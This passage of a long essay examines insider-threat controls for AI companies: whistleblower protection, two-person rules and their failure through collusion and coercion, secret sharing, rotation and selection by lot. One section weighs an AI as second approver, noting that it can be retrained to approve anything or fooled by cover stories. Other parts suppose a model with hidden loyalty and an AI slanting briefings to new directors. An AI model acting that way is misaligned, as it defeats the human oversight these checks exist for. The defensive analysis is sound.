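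Loyalty to procedure should settle such a dispute, but only if a procedure exists. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers write that the company was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time". An independent panel could compare dated versions of the rules with what the three shared. By October 9 OpenAI had not published its specific reasons, so outsiders and the remaining staff can't tell whether it punished a breach of trust or an act of duty. People who don't know what is allowed will tend to be very cautious, and some may stop doing things the company would have welcomed.

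On October 29 twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire staff who share safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13. They also wrote that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the lawmakers, who cited the *New York Times*, the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

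### Legal protection for whistleblowers

An employee who gets that answer might consider going to the government. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, conclude that it is unclear whether American law would protect someone who did so. The United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal protections for private-sector staff mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, and releasing a dangerous model might not break any law.

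| Law or proposal | Who it covers | Dangers they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal employees | A "substantial and specific" danger to the public |
| California's SB 53 | AI developers' staff who handle serious safety risks | A risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | AI company employees | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security |
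| Amendment to the annual defense bill (proposed) | AI company employees and contractors | Nearly the same as the bill |

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed the defense bill amendment. Neither was law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. The lower threshold is an advantage over California's law, because an engineer who sees that a model's safeguards are failing can rarely show that 50 people will be hurt. It would also cover some mistaken warnings, which seems acceptable as long as staff take their warnings to officials who can keep secrets.

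Even under a good law, the employee has to prove why the company acted. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

Money can also keep people quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Many people would have signed, so a company that wants honest warnings should not make departing employees risk their shares to give them.

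The proposed laws might not have helped Korbak, Wang and Balesni. These laws mainly protect reports to managers, regulators or Congress, and would probably not cover messages to a researcher at another organization. An AI company could fill this gap by listing the outside bodies that staff may approach about safety and what kinds of information they may share. It should also promise not to punish anyone who keeps to the list, even if the warning proves wrong.

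Whistleblower protections work only if someone knows about the wrongdoing and is willing to report it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rate whistleblower programs as a fairly simple and nearly ready way for countries to check each other's compliance. But they consider the programs' effectiveness uncertain because it depends so much on "the number and loyalty of accomplices". AI could reduce how many accomplices are needed, and careful selection could make those who remain more loyal. Companies and governments should therefore set up these protections while powerful AI projects still need hundreds of people.

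## Two-person rules and how they fail

Advanced AI could reduce the number of accomplices a plot needs. A two-person rule increases it by requiring at least one accomplice for something a person could otherwise do alone. But the rule protects much less if whatever leads one of the two people astray also affects the other.

### Four forms of shared control

People use "two-person rule" loosely for several arrangements, which have different weaknesses.

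| Form | What it requires | How one person might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person presence | A second qualified person watches the work and can stop it | Wait until the other person leaves or falls asleep |
| Dual authorisation | Two people approve an act before it can happen | Use the other person's password, or describe the act misleadingly |
| Separation of duties | Different people carry out different steps | Take over both jobs when the office is short of staff |
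| Split secret | Each person holds only part of a code or key | Copy the whole secret once the others have helped rebuild it |

A two-person rule works only if the person watching understands the work. An accountant could watch an engineer corrupt a training run and see nothing wrong. The US rule for nuclear weapons requires both people to be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. The two-person cockpit rule that followed the Germanwings crash is weaker in this respect, because a flight attendant standing in for one pilot can open the door but can't judge how the other is flying.

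Dual authorisation suits computer systems because the two people can approve an action from different places. In 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden copied a huge number of secret files, the head of the US National Security Agency announced a two-person rule for its system administrators. Snowden had reportedly persuaded colleagues to give him their passwords, though he denies this. Password sharing can also defeat a two-person rule if the only check is two passwords, because one person can enter both.

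Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 because it lacked separation of duties. Nick Leeson ran both the trading in its Singapore office and the department that recorded and settled the trades, so he could hide his losses until they reached £827 million. An independent settlement clerk would probably have noticed the losses much sooner.

### How a Minuteman launch works

The Minuteman III, the US missile kept in underground silos, combines several of these forms. Two officers staff each launch control center. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at a center that is now a museum:

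1. A coded order arrives, and both officers check that it is authentic.
2. They open a safe and take out two launch keys.
3. They turn the keys at the same moment. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person can't turn both.
4. This counts as one vote. The missiles launch only after a second vote, from another control center or an airborne command post.

Five two-officer crews share control of a squadron of 50 missiles, and any two crews can launch them. Six officers who made up three whole crews could therefore refuse without stopping a launch, as Knight-Boyle (2025) points out in *All the King's Weapons*. Four officers from four different crews could stop it, because only one crew could then vote to launch, though an airborne command post might supply the missing vote.

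The designers wanted to prevent both unauthorised launches and failures to launch. If each officer has an independent 5% chance of failing to turn the key, a crew fails 9.75% of the time, but the chance that fewer than two of the five crews vote is only about 0.04%. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, says that crews can also override a control center that tries to block an authorised launch.

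Since 1977 the crews have also needed an unlock code that arrives with the launch order. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, says that before then the code was eight zeros and every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair cites a 1973 manual that gives eight zeros as the normal setting, and an official history according to which the 1977 change removed the code from the control centers. The history supports the more important point that crews used to have everything they needed to unlock their missiles.

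The Air Force made the change because it had decided to let one officer in each crew nap. It wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, who would be on duty more often. Crews had already been napping for years in breach of the two-person rule. Keeping the code elsewhere made up for having only one officer awake.

### Splitting a secret

The simplest way to divide a 12-digit code between two people is to give each of them half, but this leaves each person only a million possibilities to try instead of a trillion. If either person loses their half, nobody can use the code. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, solved both problems with a method that lets any k of n holders rebuild the secret, while k − 1 holders together learn nothing about it.

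Ordinary locks can do the same job, but not conveniently. If 11 scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present, they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

Shamir's method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The arithmetic uses a clock with 13 numbers, from 0 to 12, so that 13 becomes 0, 14 becomes 1 and so on. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random step, say 4, and adds it to the secret once for the first holder, twice for the second and three times for the third:

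| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 + 4 = 11 | 11 |
| Ben | 7 + 8 = 15 | 2 |
| Chloe | 7 + 12 = 19 | 6 |

If Ana and Ben meet, they can count 4 steps forward from 11 to 2 on this clock, then go back 4 from Ana's share to get the secret, 7. Ana can't do this alone, because every secret from 0 to 12 fits her share for some number of steps, and each number of steps is equally likely. Chloe could lose her share without locking the others out.

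Real systems use enormous numbers in place of 13. To require k holders instead of two, they replace the line with a curve:

q(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Here s is the secret, the other coefficients are random, and holder number x receives q(x). It takes k points to fix the curve.

In Shamir's example, a company signs its checks electronically with a key split into shares, any three of which are enough to sign. If each executive holds one share, a dishonest one needs two accomplices. The company can replace everyone's shares without changing the key, so that a thief can't combine a share stolen this year with one stolen last year. But it can also give its president three shares, which lets the president sign alone. A board told that "three shares are required" should therefore ask how many the chief executive holds.

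Secret sharing protects a key only while the key is in pieces. Some machine has to rebuild the key to use it, and whoever controls that machine may be able to keep a copy. Shamir's signing device creates a temporary copy and then destroys it, so the company has to trust the device.

### The arithmetic of two people

Suppose each of two people would act wrongly with probability p. If their conduct is independent, the chance that both would is p². If it has a correlation of r, the chance is:

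P(both) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If each person has a 1% chance of being willing to do wrong (p = 0.01) and the two are independent, the chance that both are willing is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. With a correlation of r = 0.2, the chance rises to 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.0099, or about 0.0021 (1 in 480), which is 21 times as high. When one person is willing, the chance that the other is too is then about 21% instead of 1%. The second person still reduces the risk, but about fivefold rather than a hundredfold.

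The rule can also block valid acts. If each person independently makes a wrongful refusal 5% of the time, both agree to only 0.95² = 90.25% of valid acts, so 9.75% fail. US Strategic Command takes this kind of failure seriously and has a measure for the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything necessary to carry it out, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*.

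Requiring k of n people can reduce both problems. The table uses the same 1% and 5% figures. For the correlated cases, it assumes a beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of people.

| Who must agree | Wrongful act succeeds, independent | Wrongful act succeeds, correlated | Valid act fails, independent | Valid act fails, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
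| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 0.21% | 9.75% | 8.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.48% | 0.73% | 2.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.34% | 0.12% | 2.0% |

If people decide independently, requiring approval from three of five blocks fewer valid acts and lets through fewer wrongful ones than requiring it from two of two. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.2, the three-of-five rule still blocks fewer valid acts but lets through more wrongful ones. Adding people to a group that thinks alike helps less than it seems to, and a plotter with five colleagues to choose from has more chances to find a willing one.

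The correlation between two people's wrongdoing can also rise without either becoming more dishonest. If it rises from 0.05 to 0.3 after two colleagues spend years in the same office, while each one's chance of acting wrongly stays at 1%, the chance that both would act wrongly rises from about 0.06% to 0.31%. Two-person rules are therefore a poor defense against value drift that both people share.

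### Collusion

In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) found that a second person made cheating easier in a dice experiment with German students, though one might expect embarrassment alone to make it harder. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number. A partner saw the report, then rolled in private and reported too. If the numbers matched, each player received that many euros. Otherwise they got nothing. Each pair did this 20 times.

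Having a partner made people lie more. Pairs reported matches 81.5% of the time, while people who played both roles alone, for the same prize, reported them 55% of the time. Honest pairs would have matched about 16.7% of the time.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how large r can be. Weisel and Shalvi called first players "brazen" if they reported a six every time, and second players "brazen" if they reported a match every time. Five of the 20 first players and ten of the 20 second players were brazen. All five brazen first players had a brazen partner, which gives a correlation of about 0.58. The counts from repeat experiments in Britain imply a correlation of about 0.42.

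These were students lying about small sums from a research budget, and nobody could catch them. A correlation for petty lies doesn't carry over to something like sabotaging an AI model, which far fewer people would consider. The partners also influenced each other over 20 rounds, whereas an approver may see a wrongful request only once. Still, 0.2 doesn't seem too high an assumption for two people who work together every day.

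Pairs reported far fewer matches when only one player could profit from them. When the second player got a fixed €1 per round, pairs reported 8.3 matches out of 20, compared with 16.3 when both shared the prize. Honest players would be expected to report only 3.3, so some people still lied purely for their partner's benefit. Fixing the first player's pay instead had nearly the same effect.

Investigators of real fraud see the same danger. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from an international association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their employers:

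| Culprits | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get around controls that would stop one person. That is plausible, but larger frauds may also need more people for other reasons. The cases include only frauds that someone discovered, and they don't show how many employees gave up because they couldn't find an accomplice. Still, about half of the cases had at least two culprits, so accomplices aren't rare.

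The accomplice is often an outsider. Median losses were $372,000 when a customer took part, $240,000 when a supplier did, and $200,000 when other employees did. An approver from another company is therefore no protection if that company profits from the same deal.

### Coercion

A two-person rule can also fail when someone threatens two honest people. Northern Bank in Belfast required two people to open its vault, so in December 2004 armed gangs went to the homes of two bank officials and took members of their families hostage. The next day the officials went to work as usual and helped the robbers remove £26.5 million from the vault. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, discuss the robbery in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014).

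Vetting wouldn't have helped, because the officials didn't need to be greedy, disloyal or unstable. In the formula, p may be tiny on an ordinary day, but r is close to 1 if an attacker can find both people.

A company could make it harder for a gang to coerce both approvers by keeping the second approver's identity secret, or by placing that person in another city, where the gang would have to run a second operation. It could also impose a delay that neither approver can shorten. A gang may be able to hold two families overnight, but holding them for three days without anyone noticing is much harder. Approvers also need a way to signal that they are under threat, such as a code that appears to work but alerts security. They won't use it unless they trust security to respond without getting their families killed.

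### Rank and the president's sole authority

A two-person rule does little to restrain a boss whom the second person must obey. The US nuclear launch system involves many people, but only the president decides whether to use the weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order.

The president proves who they are with a code from a card, and a command center turns the order into a short coded message. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with the ones in their safe. Harold Hering saw that such checks can show that an order is authentic but not that it is wise. Knight-Boyle writes that crews in underground bunkers have effectively no context, so they can't even tell whether the order is legal.

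Senior officers at the command center know more. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning to order a strike, officers would ask what was going on and bring in other advisers. They must also refuse an illegal order. Kehler thought it implausible that they would simply comply, but couldn't rule it out. The Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would more often lead to discussion and a changed order than to a refusal.

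Wiese writes that the Personnel Reliability Program also weeds out officers who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. This makes a valid launch order more likely to be carried out, but it makes both officers more likely to obey a terrible one.

In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's erratic behavior, told military officials to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order. This was an attempt to create an informal two-person rule. The officials would have had no duty to follow it, and Nixon could have dismissed Schlesinger if he had found out.

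According to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, President Truman introduced the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike partly to limit what his generals could do. It still guards against a rogue general. The best argument for keeping it is speed, since a president might have less than ten minutes to respond to incoming missiles. A CSIS brief on proposals to also require approval from cabinet members or congressional leaders reports concerns that delay and uncertainty could weaken deterrence.

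That argument is much weaker when no attack is on the way. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that, except under enemy attack, the defense secretary should certify that a launch order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal. Knight-Boyle objects that this would give unelected officials a veto, that people could argue over what counts as an attack, and that a presidential appointee is unlikely to be much of a check. After reviewing the alternatives, Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available system as long as nuclear weapons exist.

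The objection about appointees is hard to answer. A leader of Congress would be more independent because the president can't dismiss them, but giving a legislator a veto over the military might be unconstitutional. The problem is easier for an AI company, because its board can lawfully require a second approval for the chief executive's most dangerous decisions, and the company seldom has to decide within ten minutes. The approver should answer to the board, and the chief executive should have no say in the approver's pay or dismissal.

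A two-person rule has to bind senior leaders as well as junior staff. In data from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, about nine times the median for ordinary employees. Over half of the frauds happened because controls were missing or because someone overrode them. Owners and executives received no internal punishment in 12% of their cases, compared with 2% for managers and for other employees.

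### Habit and shirking

Even people who are free to object may stop paying attention. In 2013, missile officers left blast doors open while a partner slept. The rules allowed one officer to sleep, but only with the door closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*. The general in charge called it a problem of discipline, not training. But the crews had probably opened the door many times without anything happening, which made an inconvenient precaution easy to drop.

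Scott Sagan explains in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) how adding guards can make a nuclear site less secure. A single cause can defeat all of them at once. Each guard may also do less because the others are there, which Sagan calls "social shirking". Managers may take more risks because they feel well protected.

Shirking can make two reviewers less effective than one. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 90% of dangerous requests, but relaxes and catches only 60% when a colleague also reviews them. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%.

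Adding guards also adds risk if each one can do harm alone. If 1% of guards are potential traitors, a team of five has a 4.9% chance of including at least one, and a team of ten has a 9.6% chance. Extra guards make a site safer only if the rules stop any one of them from acting alone.

Two of Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot her dead in her garden in New Delhi on October 31, 1984. Both were Sikhs, angry that she had sent the army into the Golden Temple, the holiest Sikh shrine, a few months earlier. Bunn and Sagan use the killing to show that trusted guards can be the threat. It also shows that one event can affect two people together. By most accounts, officials had moved Sikh guards away from her and she had them brought back. Excluding all Sikh guards would have punished many loyal ones for their religion. It would have been better to ensure that people with the same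 recent grievance weren't each other's only check.

*Insider Threats*, a book Bunn and Sagan later edited, includes the case of Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist. The FBI concluded that Ivins sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Part of its evidence was that he had spent unusually long evenings alone in a secure laboratory. Ivins died before a trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence was weaker than the FBI had suggested. A second scientist in the room might have prevented the crime or cleared Ivins of suspicion, but only if that scientist had watched what he was doing.

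Companies can measure inattention by planting faulty requests. Suppose a company sends the same 200 faulty requests to two approvers separately. Each wrongly approves 20, including 6 that both approve. If their mistakes were independent, they would both approve only about 2. The correlation between their mistakes is (0.03 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.22. The company could then change what the approvers see, or replace one of them, and test again. This test measures shared mistakes and provides little evidence about whether the two would join in a deliberate plot.

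### What makes a second person independent

Independence depends on what the two people have in common. Pay is probably the easiest of these to change. If an engineer and an approver both receive a bonus when a model ships on time, they are in much the same position as Weisel and Shalvi's pairs. The approver should get a fixed salary and no shares whose value depends on the release.

Choosing a second person who works for a separate employer helps with loyalty, because an outsider has less reason to fear the company's managers. But this isn't enough if the company can cancel the outsider's contract whenever it gets an unwelcome answer. The outsider also needs enough technical knowledge to understand a request, and access to secrets, which makes them one more person who could leak. For routine acts, an employee from another department with a different boss may be a better choice.

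The approver's need for information is easier to overlook. A requester might ask to turn off a model's safety filter "for a two-hour test". An approver who sees only that sentence, like a launch crew, can check little beyond the requester's name. They should also see the actual change to the software, which users it will affect and whether it will be reversed automatically after two hours. The system should supply this information directly, because a requester who writes the summary can mislead any number of honest approvers.

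The requester shouldn't choose the approver either. Someone who can ask ten colleagues until one agrees is in effect checked only by the most compliant of them. The system should record refusals and show them to the next approver.

A two-person rule slows work down, so a company should reserve it for acts that are dangerous and hard to reverse, such as copying a model's weights. If staff need two approvals for everything, they will look for ways around the rule, and approvers will click "yes" without reading the requests.

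### An AI as second key-holder

An AI system could be the second approver. It wouldn't get bored after a thousand requests, it has no family for a gang to take hostage, and it could read every line of a software change in seconds. It could also review requests at 3 a.m., when a tired human would be tempted to approve them without checking.

However, whoever controls the AI's training could remove its refusals, as with any model. The AI would then approve whatever that person wanted, so r would be 1. The formula becomes p² + p(1 − p), which equals p, so the risk would be the same as with one person even though the rule requires two keys.

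The same applies to anyone who can change the AI's instructions, replace it with another version, edit the logs it reads, or switch it off and fall back on a single approval. An honest AI can also be fooled. In Canale's tests, cover stories in security logs fooled the language models. A requester who can try different wordings in private may find one that works every time, which would be much harder to do with a human approver.

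Governments have been wary of giving AI this kind of role in nuclear war. US policy requires a human to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping of China agreed on the same principle in 2024, as Dumbacher recounts. An AI that could only block a launch would raise a different worry, because a fault or a hacker could leave a country unable to launch during an attack. At an AI company, neither the staff nor an AI should be able to block an emergency shutdown.

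Adding an AI to two human approvers would be safer than replacing one of them with it. If all three had to agree and each independently refused 5% of valid requests, about 14% of valid requests would be blocked, so the company would need a quick way to appeal to people outside the requester's team. The AI shouldn't judge requests from its own developers. An outside body could keep a fixed copy of the approved version and check that the company was running it. Any update should need approval from people the requester doesn't manage. The AI also shouldn't be a copy of the model whose release or training it is judging, since both might have the same flaw or hidden loyalty.

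## Rotation, term limits and selection by lot

To make two people an effective check on each other, a company has to know what they have in common. Some older methods require less knowledge about each person. An institution can move staff between jobs, make them take leave, limit how long anyone serves, or fill an office by random draw without finding out who is dangerous.

Rotation is meant to break up partnerships before they turn corrupt. Compulsory leave is meant to expose misconduct that someone has to be at work to keep hiding. Term limits leave less time for office-holders to become impossible to remove or for their values to drift. Selection by lot gives a person who schemes for an office no better chance of getting it than anyone else in the pool.

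### Compulsory leave

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) followed several large trading losses caused by illegal activity. It calls for bank staff in jobs such as trading and wire transfers to stay away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, because most frauds require the wrongdoer to be there continually, for example to keep adjusting a falsified record.

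When an employee takes required leave, the Federal Reserve wants the bank to cut off their remote access and stop colleagues from carrying out their instructions. Another employee must do the absent person's daily work, and the leave must last long enough for pending transactions to clear. Managers can make exceptions, but they should document them and tell the internal auditors.

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, built up hidden bets that cost it €4.9 billion in January 2008. The bank's own investigation, *Mission Green* (2008), found 947 fictitious trades that made his real positions look safe. He cancelled the fictitious trades before anyone asked the other party to confirm them, then entered new ones. Someone filling in for him would probably have found trades that nobody could explain.

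One of Kerviel's superiors formally raised his reluctance to take leave four times, but accepted his explanation that his father had died. Kerviel took only four days off in 2007, according to Finextra's *Government report alleges risk and security failures at SocGen*.

Even two weeks away might not have exposed him. The bank's investigators suspected that his trading assistant, who had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, was helping him. They could not question the assistant and left the matter to the courts. An accomplice who covers for an absent colleague can keep the fraud hidden, so the stand-in should come from another team.

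Organizations that use job rotation and mandatory vacations have median fraud losses 49% lower than those that don't, according to *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, accounting firm Porte Brown's summary of the 2026 study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Organizations with these policies probably have other good controls too, so rotation and vacations may explain only part of the difference.

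An AI company could apply the same rule to anyone who administers model weights or security logs. It would also have to pause any AI agents running under the absent person's account, since these could continue the concealment. A chief executive should take the same leave, while a deputy chosen by the board handles approvals and correspondence. But compulsory leave does little about a theft that is already finished, such as when an engineer copies the weights just before going on holiday.

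### Rotation and bribery

In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation of officials in jobs exposed to corruption. In *Staff Rotation*, the economist Klaus Abbink (1999) tested the idea with students in Bonn. Half played firms and half played officials, though he never mentioned bribery in the instructions.

In each round, a firm could offer an official a bribe of up to 9 talers, a play currency. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers, and the official received three times any bribe they accepted. The official then chose between an honest decision and a favor to the firm. The honest decision paid the firm and the official 36 talers each. The favor paid the firm 56 and the official 30, but took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. A bribe of 6 that bought a favor left both players with 48, while the others lost a total of 48. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3%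 chance that both players would lose everything they had earned and leave the game.

Some pairs stayed together for all 30 rounds. In the other sessions, the computer matched firms and officials afresh each round.

| | Fixed pairs | New match each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds in which the official did the favor | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Rotation cut bribes by 44% and harmful favors by 67%. An official who took a bribe from a regular partner and then decided honestly could expect no more bribes from that partner, but had much less to lose by doing this to a stranger. Rotated officials did return favors less often, even after taking a bribe.

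The experiment represents an ideal kind of rotation, in which nobody knew whom they were facing. A real firm can ask around about the new official. Abbink also left out the costs of retraining people and of hiring staff who can do several jobs.

Later experiments give clearer evidence that rotation affects officials than that it affects bribers. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned favors less often when matched with strangers. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but that officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

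An AI company could rotate the people who approve access to model weights, so that no requester and approver work together for years. The company should assign an approver only after receiving the request. Otherwise, a requester with one friend among ten approvers could wait for the friend's turn.

### One holder or ten

Rotating people out of a job altogether is riskier, because it gives more people access. Suppose 2% of candidates are dangerous and a company must fill a post for 20 years. The chance that at least one holder is dangerous is 2% if one person holds the post throughout, but 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, if ten people hold it for two years each.

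But the expected time with a dangerous person in the post is 0.4 years either way (0.02 × 20 with one holder, 10 × 0.02 × 2 with ten). Whether rotation helps depends on how long it takes to do the harm.

| Time needed to do the harm | Chance of harm, one holder | Chance of harm, ten holders |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 2% | 18% |
| Five years | 2% | 0% |

The 0% assumes that no holder continues a predecessor's plan. Many harms fall between these extremes, growing steadily the longer a dangerous person stays. If the harm one such person does is proportional to tᵃ, where t is their time in the post, then n holders sharing L years do an expected harm proportional to:

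n × p × (L/n)ᵃ = p × Lᵃ × n¹⁻ᵃ

Here p is the share of candidates who are dangerous. If a is 1, the number of holders does not change the expected harm. If a is 2, a dangerous holder who stays twice as long does four times the harm, so ten holders do a tenth of the expected harm of one. If a is 0, all the harm happens on the first day, so ten holders do ten times the expected harm of one.

Value drift makes long service look worse. Suppose a holder who starts out safe has no chance of becoming dangerous in the first five years and a 1% chance in each year after that. The single holder's risk over 20 years rises from 2% to about 16%, while the ten short-term holders' combined risk stays at 18%. Nobody knows the real rate of drift, so this example only shows that a fairly low rate could cancel most of the advantage of keeping one person.

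A person could copy a model's weights in a day. If a company has ten administrators who can copy them and replaces all ten every two years, 50 people will have had access after a decade. If 2% of candidates are dangerous, the chance that at least one of the 50 is dangerous is about 64%, compared with 18% if the original ten stay and none of them becomes dangerous later. The company should therefore keep this group small and stable, and rotate duties within it.

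Entrenching control of a company usually takes years. A chief executive might need five years to put allies on the board and replace staff who would refuse orders. A four-year term limit would interrupt this, but a ten-year limit would come too late. AI may shorten the time needed, because someone who secretly trained a model to be loyal to them might need only one training run.

Office-holders can also get around term limits. Vladimir Putin reached Russia's limit of two consecutive presidential terms in 2008, became prime minister under an ally, and returned as president in 2012. China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, while Xi Jinping was president. A company's term limit for its chief executive should be in a document that the chief executive can't change, and the outgoing chief executive shouldn't choose the successor.

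### Athens and Venice

Classical Athens chose its council of 500, its judges and most of its magistrates by lot. Magistrates were volunteers aged 30 or over who served for a year. A citizen could sit on the council at most twice in his life and hold most other offices filled by lot only once.

In Athens, even a man chosen by lot had to pass a scrutiny called the *dokimasia* before taking office. Officials asked who his parents were, whether he treated them well, and whether he had paid his taxes and done his military service. Any citizen could object. The scrutiny covered status and conduct, not ability. The Athenians elected their generals instead of choosing them by lot, and could re-elect them without limit.

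After his year in office, an official faced the *euthynai*, an examination of his accounts and conduct at which any citizen could bring a complaint. Until he passed, he could not leave the country or dispose of his property. This gave officials a reason to behave well even though they could never hold the same office again.

The scrutiny before taking office could be misused for political attacks, as loyalty hearings were under later governments. In surviving speeches, accusers used it against men for what they had done under the oligarchy that ruled Athens in 404 BC.

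Venice combined lots and votes to choose its doge, the head of the republic. The full procedure dates from 1268 and lasted, with small changes, until the republic fell in 1797:

| Drawn by lot | Number of people they then elected |
|---|---|
| 30 members of the Great Council, reduced by a second draw to 9 | 40 |
| 12 of those 40 | 25 |
| 9 of those 25 | 45 |
| 11 of those 45 | 41 |

The last group of 41 electors chose the doge, who needed at least 25 votes. A family that wanted to buy the office could not tell until very late whom to bribe, and the votes between the draws by lot let electors exclude people they thought unfit.

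Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, point out that Venice was stable for centuries while Genoa, which adopted partly random selection much later, suffered civil wars between its clans. But this compares only two cities, which differed in many other ways. Venice's procedure also failed at times. In 1354 it selected Marino Faliero, who plotted the next year to make himself sole ruler and was beheaded. Doges served for life, so the Venetians restricted their powers and, in later centuries, investigated their conduct after they died.

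An AI company could use a lottery to choose the outside panels that hear appeals or review dangerous decisions. A plotter needs to corrupt two people to control a fixed panel of three. If the company instead draws three names from a pool of 30, a plotter who has corrupted five of the 30 has only about a 6% chance of getting a majority. But if the plotter makes 20 requests and each gets a new draw, the chance of getting a corrupted majority at least once is about 73%. A refused request should therefore go back to the same panel if it is resubmitted.

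### Do leaders chosen by lot behave better?

Berger and colleagues also tested whether choosing leaders by lottery makes them less arrogant. They put 864 students in Zurich into groups of six and gave everyone a quiz. In a third of the groups, the highest scorer became leader. In another third, a computer drew the leader from the top three, and in the rest it drew from all six.

The leader then divided money between themselves and five followers. An equal split gave everyone 210 units. One selfish option gave the leader 270 and each follower 130, and the other gave the leader 370 and each follower 10. The researchers counted a leader as overconfident if the leader overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly.

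The number of leaders who chose a selfish option, worked out from the published results, was:

| How the group got its leader | Overconfident leaders | Other leaders | All leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lot among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Lot among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that drawing leaders by lot from the top three reduces hubris, which they define as the abuse of power by overconfident people. The first column fits that conclusion, but leaders who weren't overconfident behaved worse under the same method. The overall difference, which is what matters to followers, is tiny.

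If the pattern is real, the partial lottery would reduce selfish choices only where more than about 46% of leaders are overconfident. That may well be true of chief executives, but the evidence comes from small groups of students making one decision about modest sums.

The lottery also selected lower-scoring leaders. Leaders chosen by score answered almost seven more questions correctly than their followers, while those drawn by lot from the top three answered about three and a half more. The experiment supports drawing lots among candidates of similar ability more than it supports picking a chief executive at random.

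### What short terms cost

The obvious objection to rotation is that it loses expertise. The manager of Kerviel's desk resigned in January 2007, and Société Générale left the job empty for two and a half months. By late March Kerviel's hidden position had reached €5.5 billion. The next manager had no specific knowledge of trading and did not examine the traders' results in detail. A company that rotates its supervisors should therefore have each one overlap with their successor and avoid moving supervisors and staff at the same time.

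Short terms can also make people care less about what happens after they leave. An executive with two years left might cut safety research that would produce results in five, or do favors for a future employer. An AI company could review executives' decisions after they leave, as Athens did with its officials, and hold back part of their pay until the review is finished. It should also require them to wait before working for a company that gained from those decisions.

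Rotation could also shift power to the people who stay, because newcomers depend on permanent staff to tell them how things work. In 2002 John Carey and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 American states and found that term limits had shifted influence towards governors and the bureaucracy.

At an AI company, the permanent staff could include an AI system. A new director might ask it what the last board decided and why, and would find it hard to tell if the answer was slanted. Whoever controlled the system's training and instructions could use it to influence one board after another. Directors should have the original records and a briefing from their predecessors, and could ask another developer's model the same questions. These checks would not help much if the company's work had become too complicated for a person to follow without AI.

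### Term rules at AI companies

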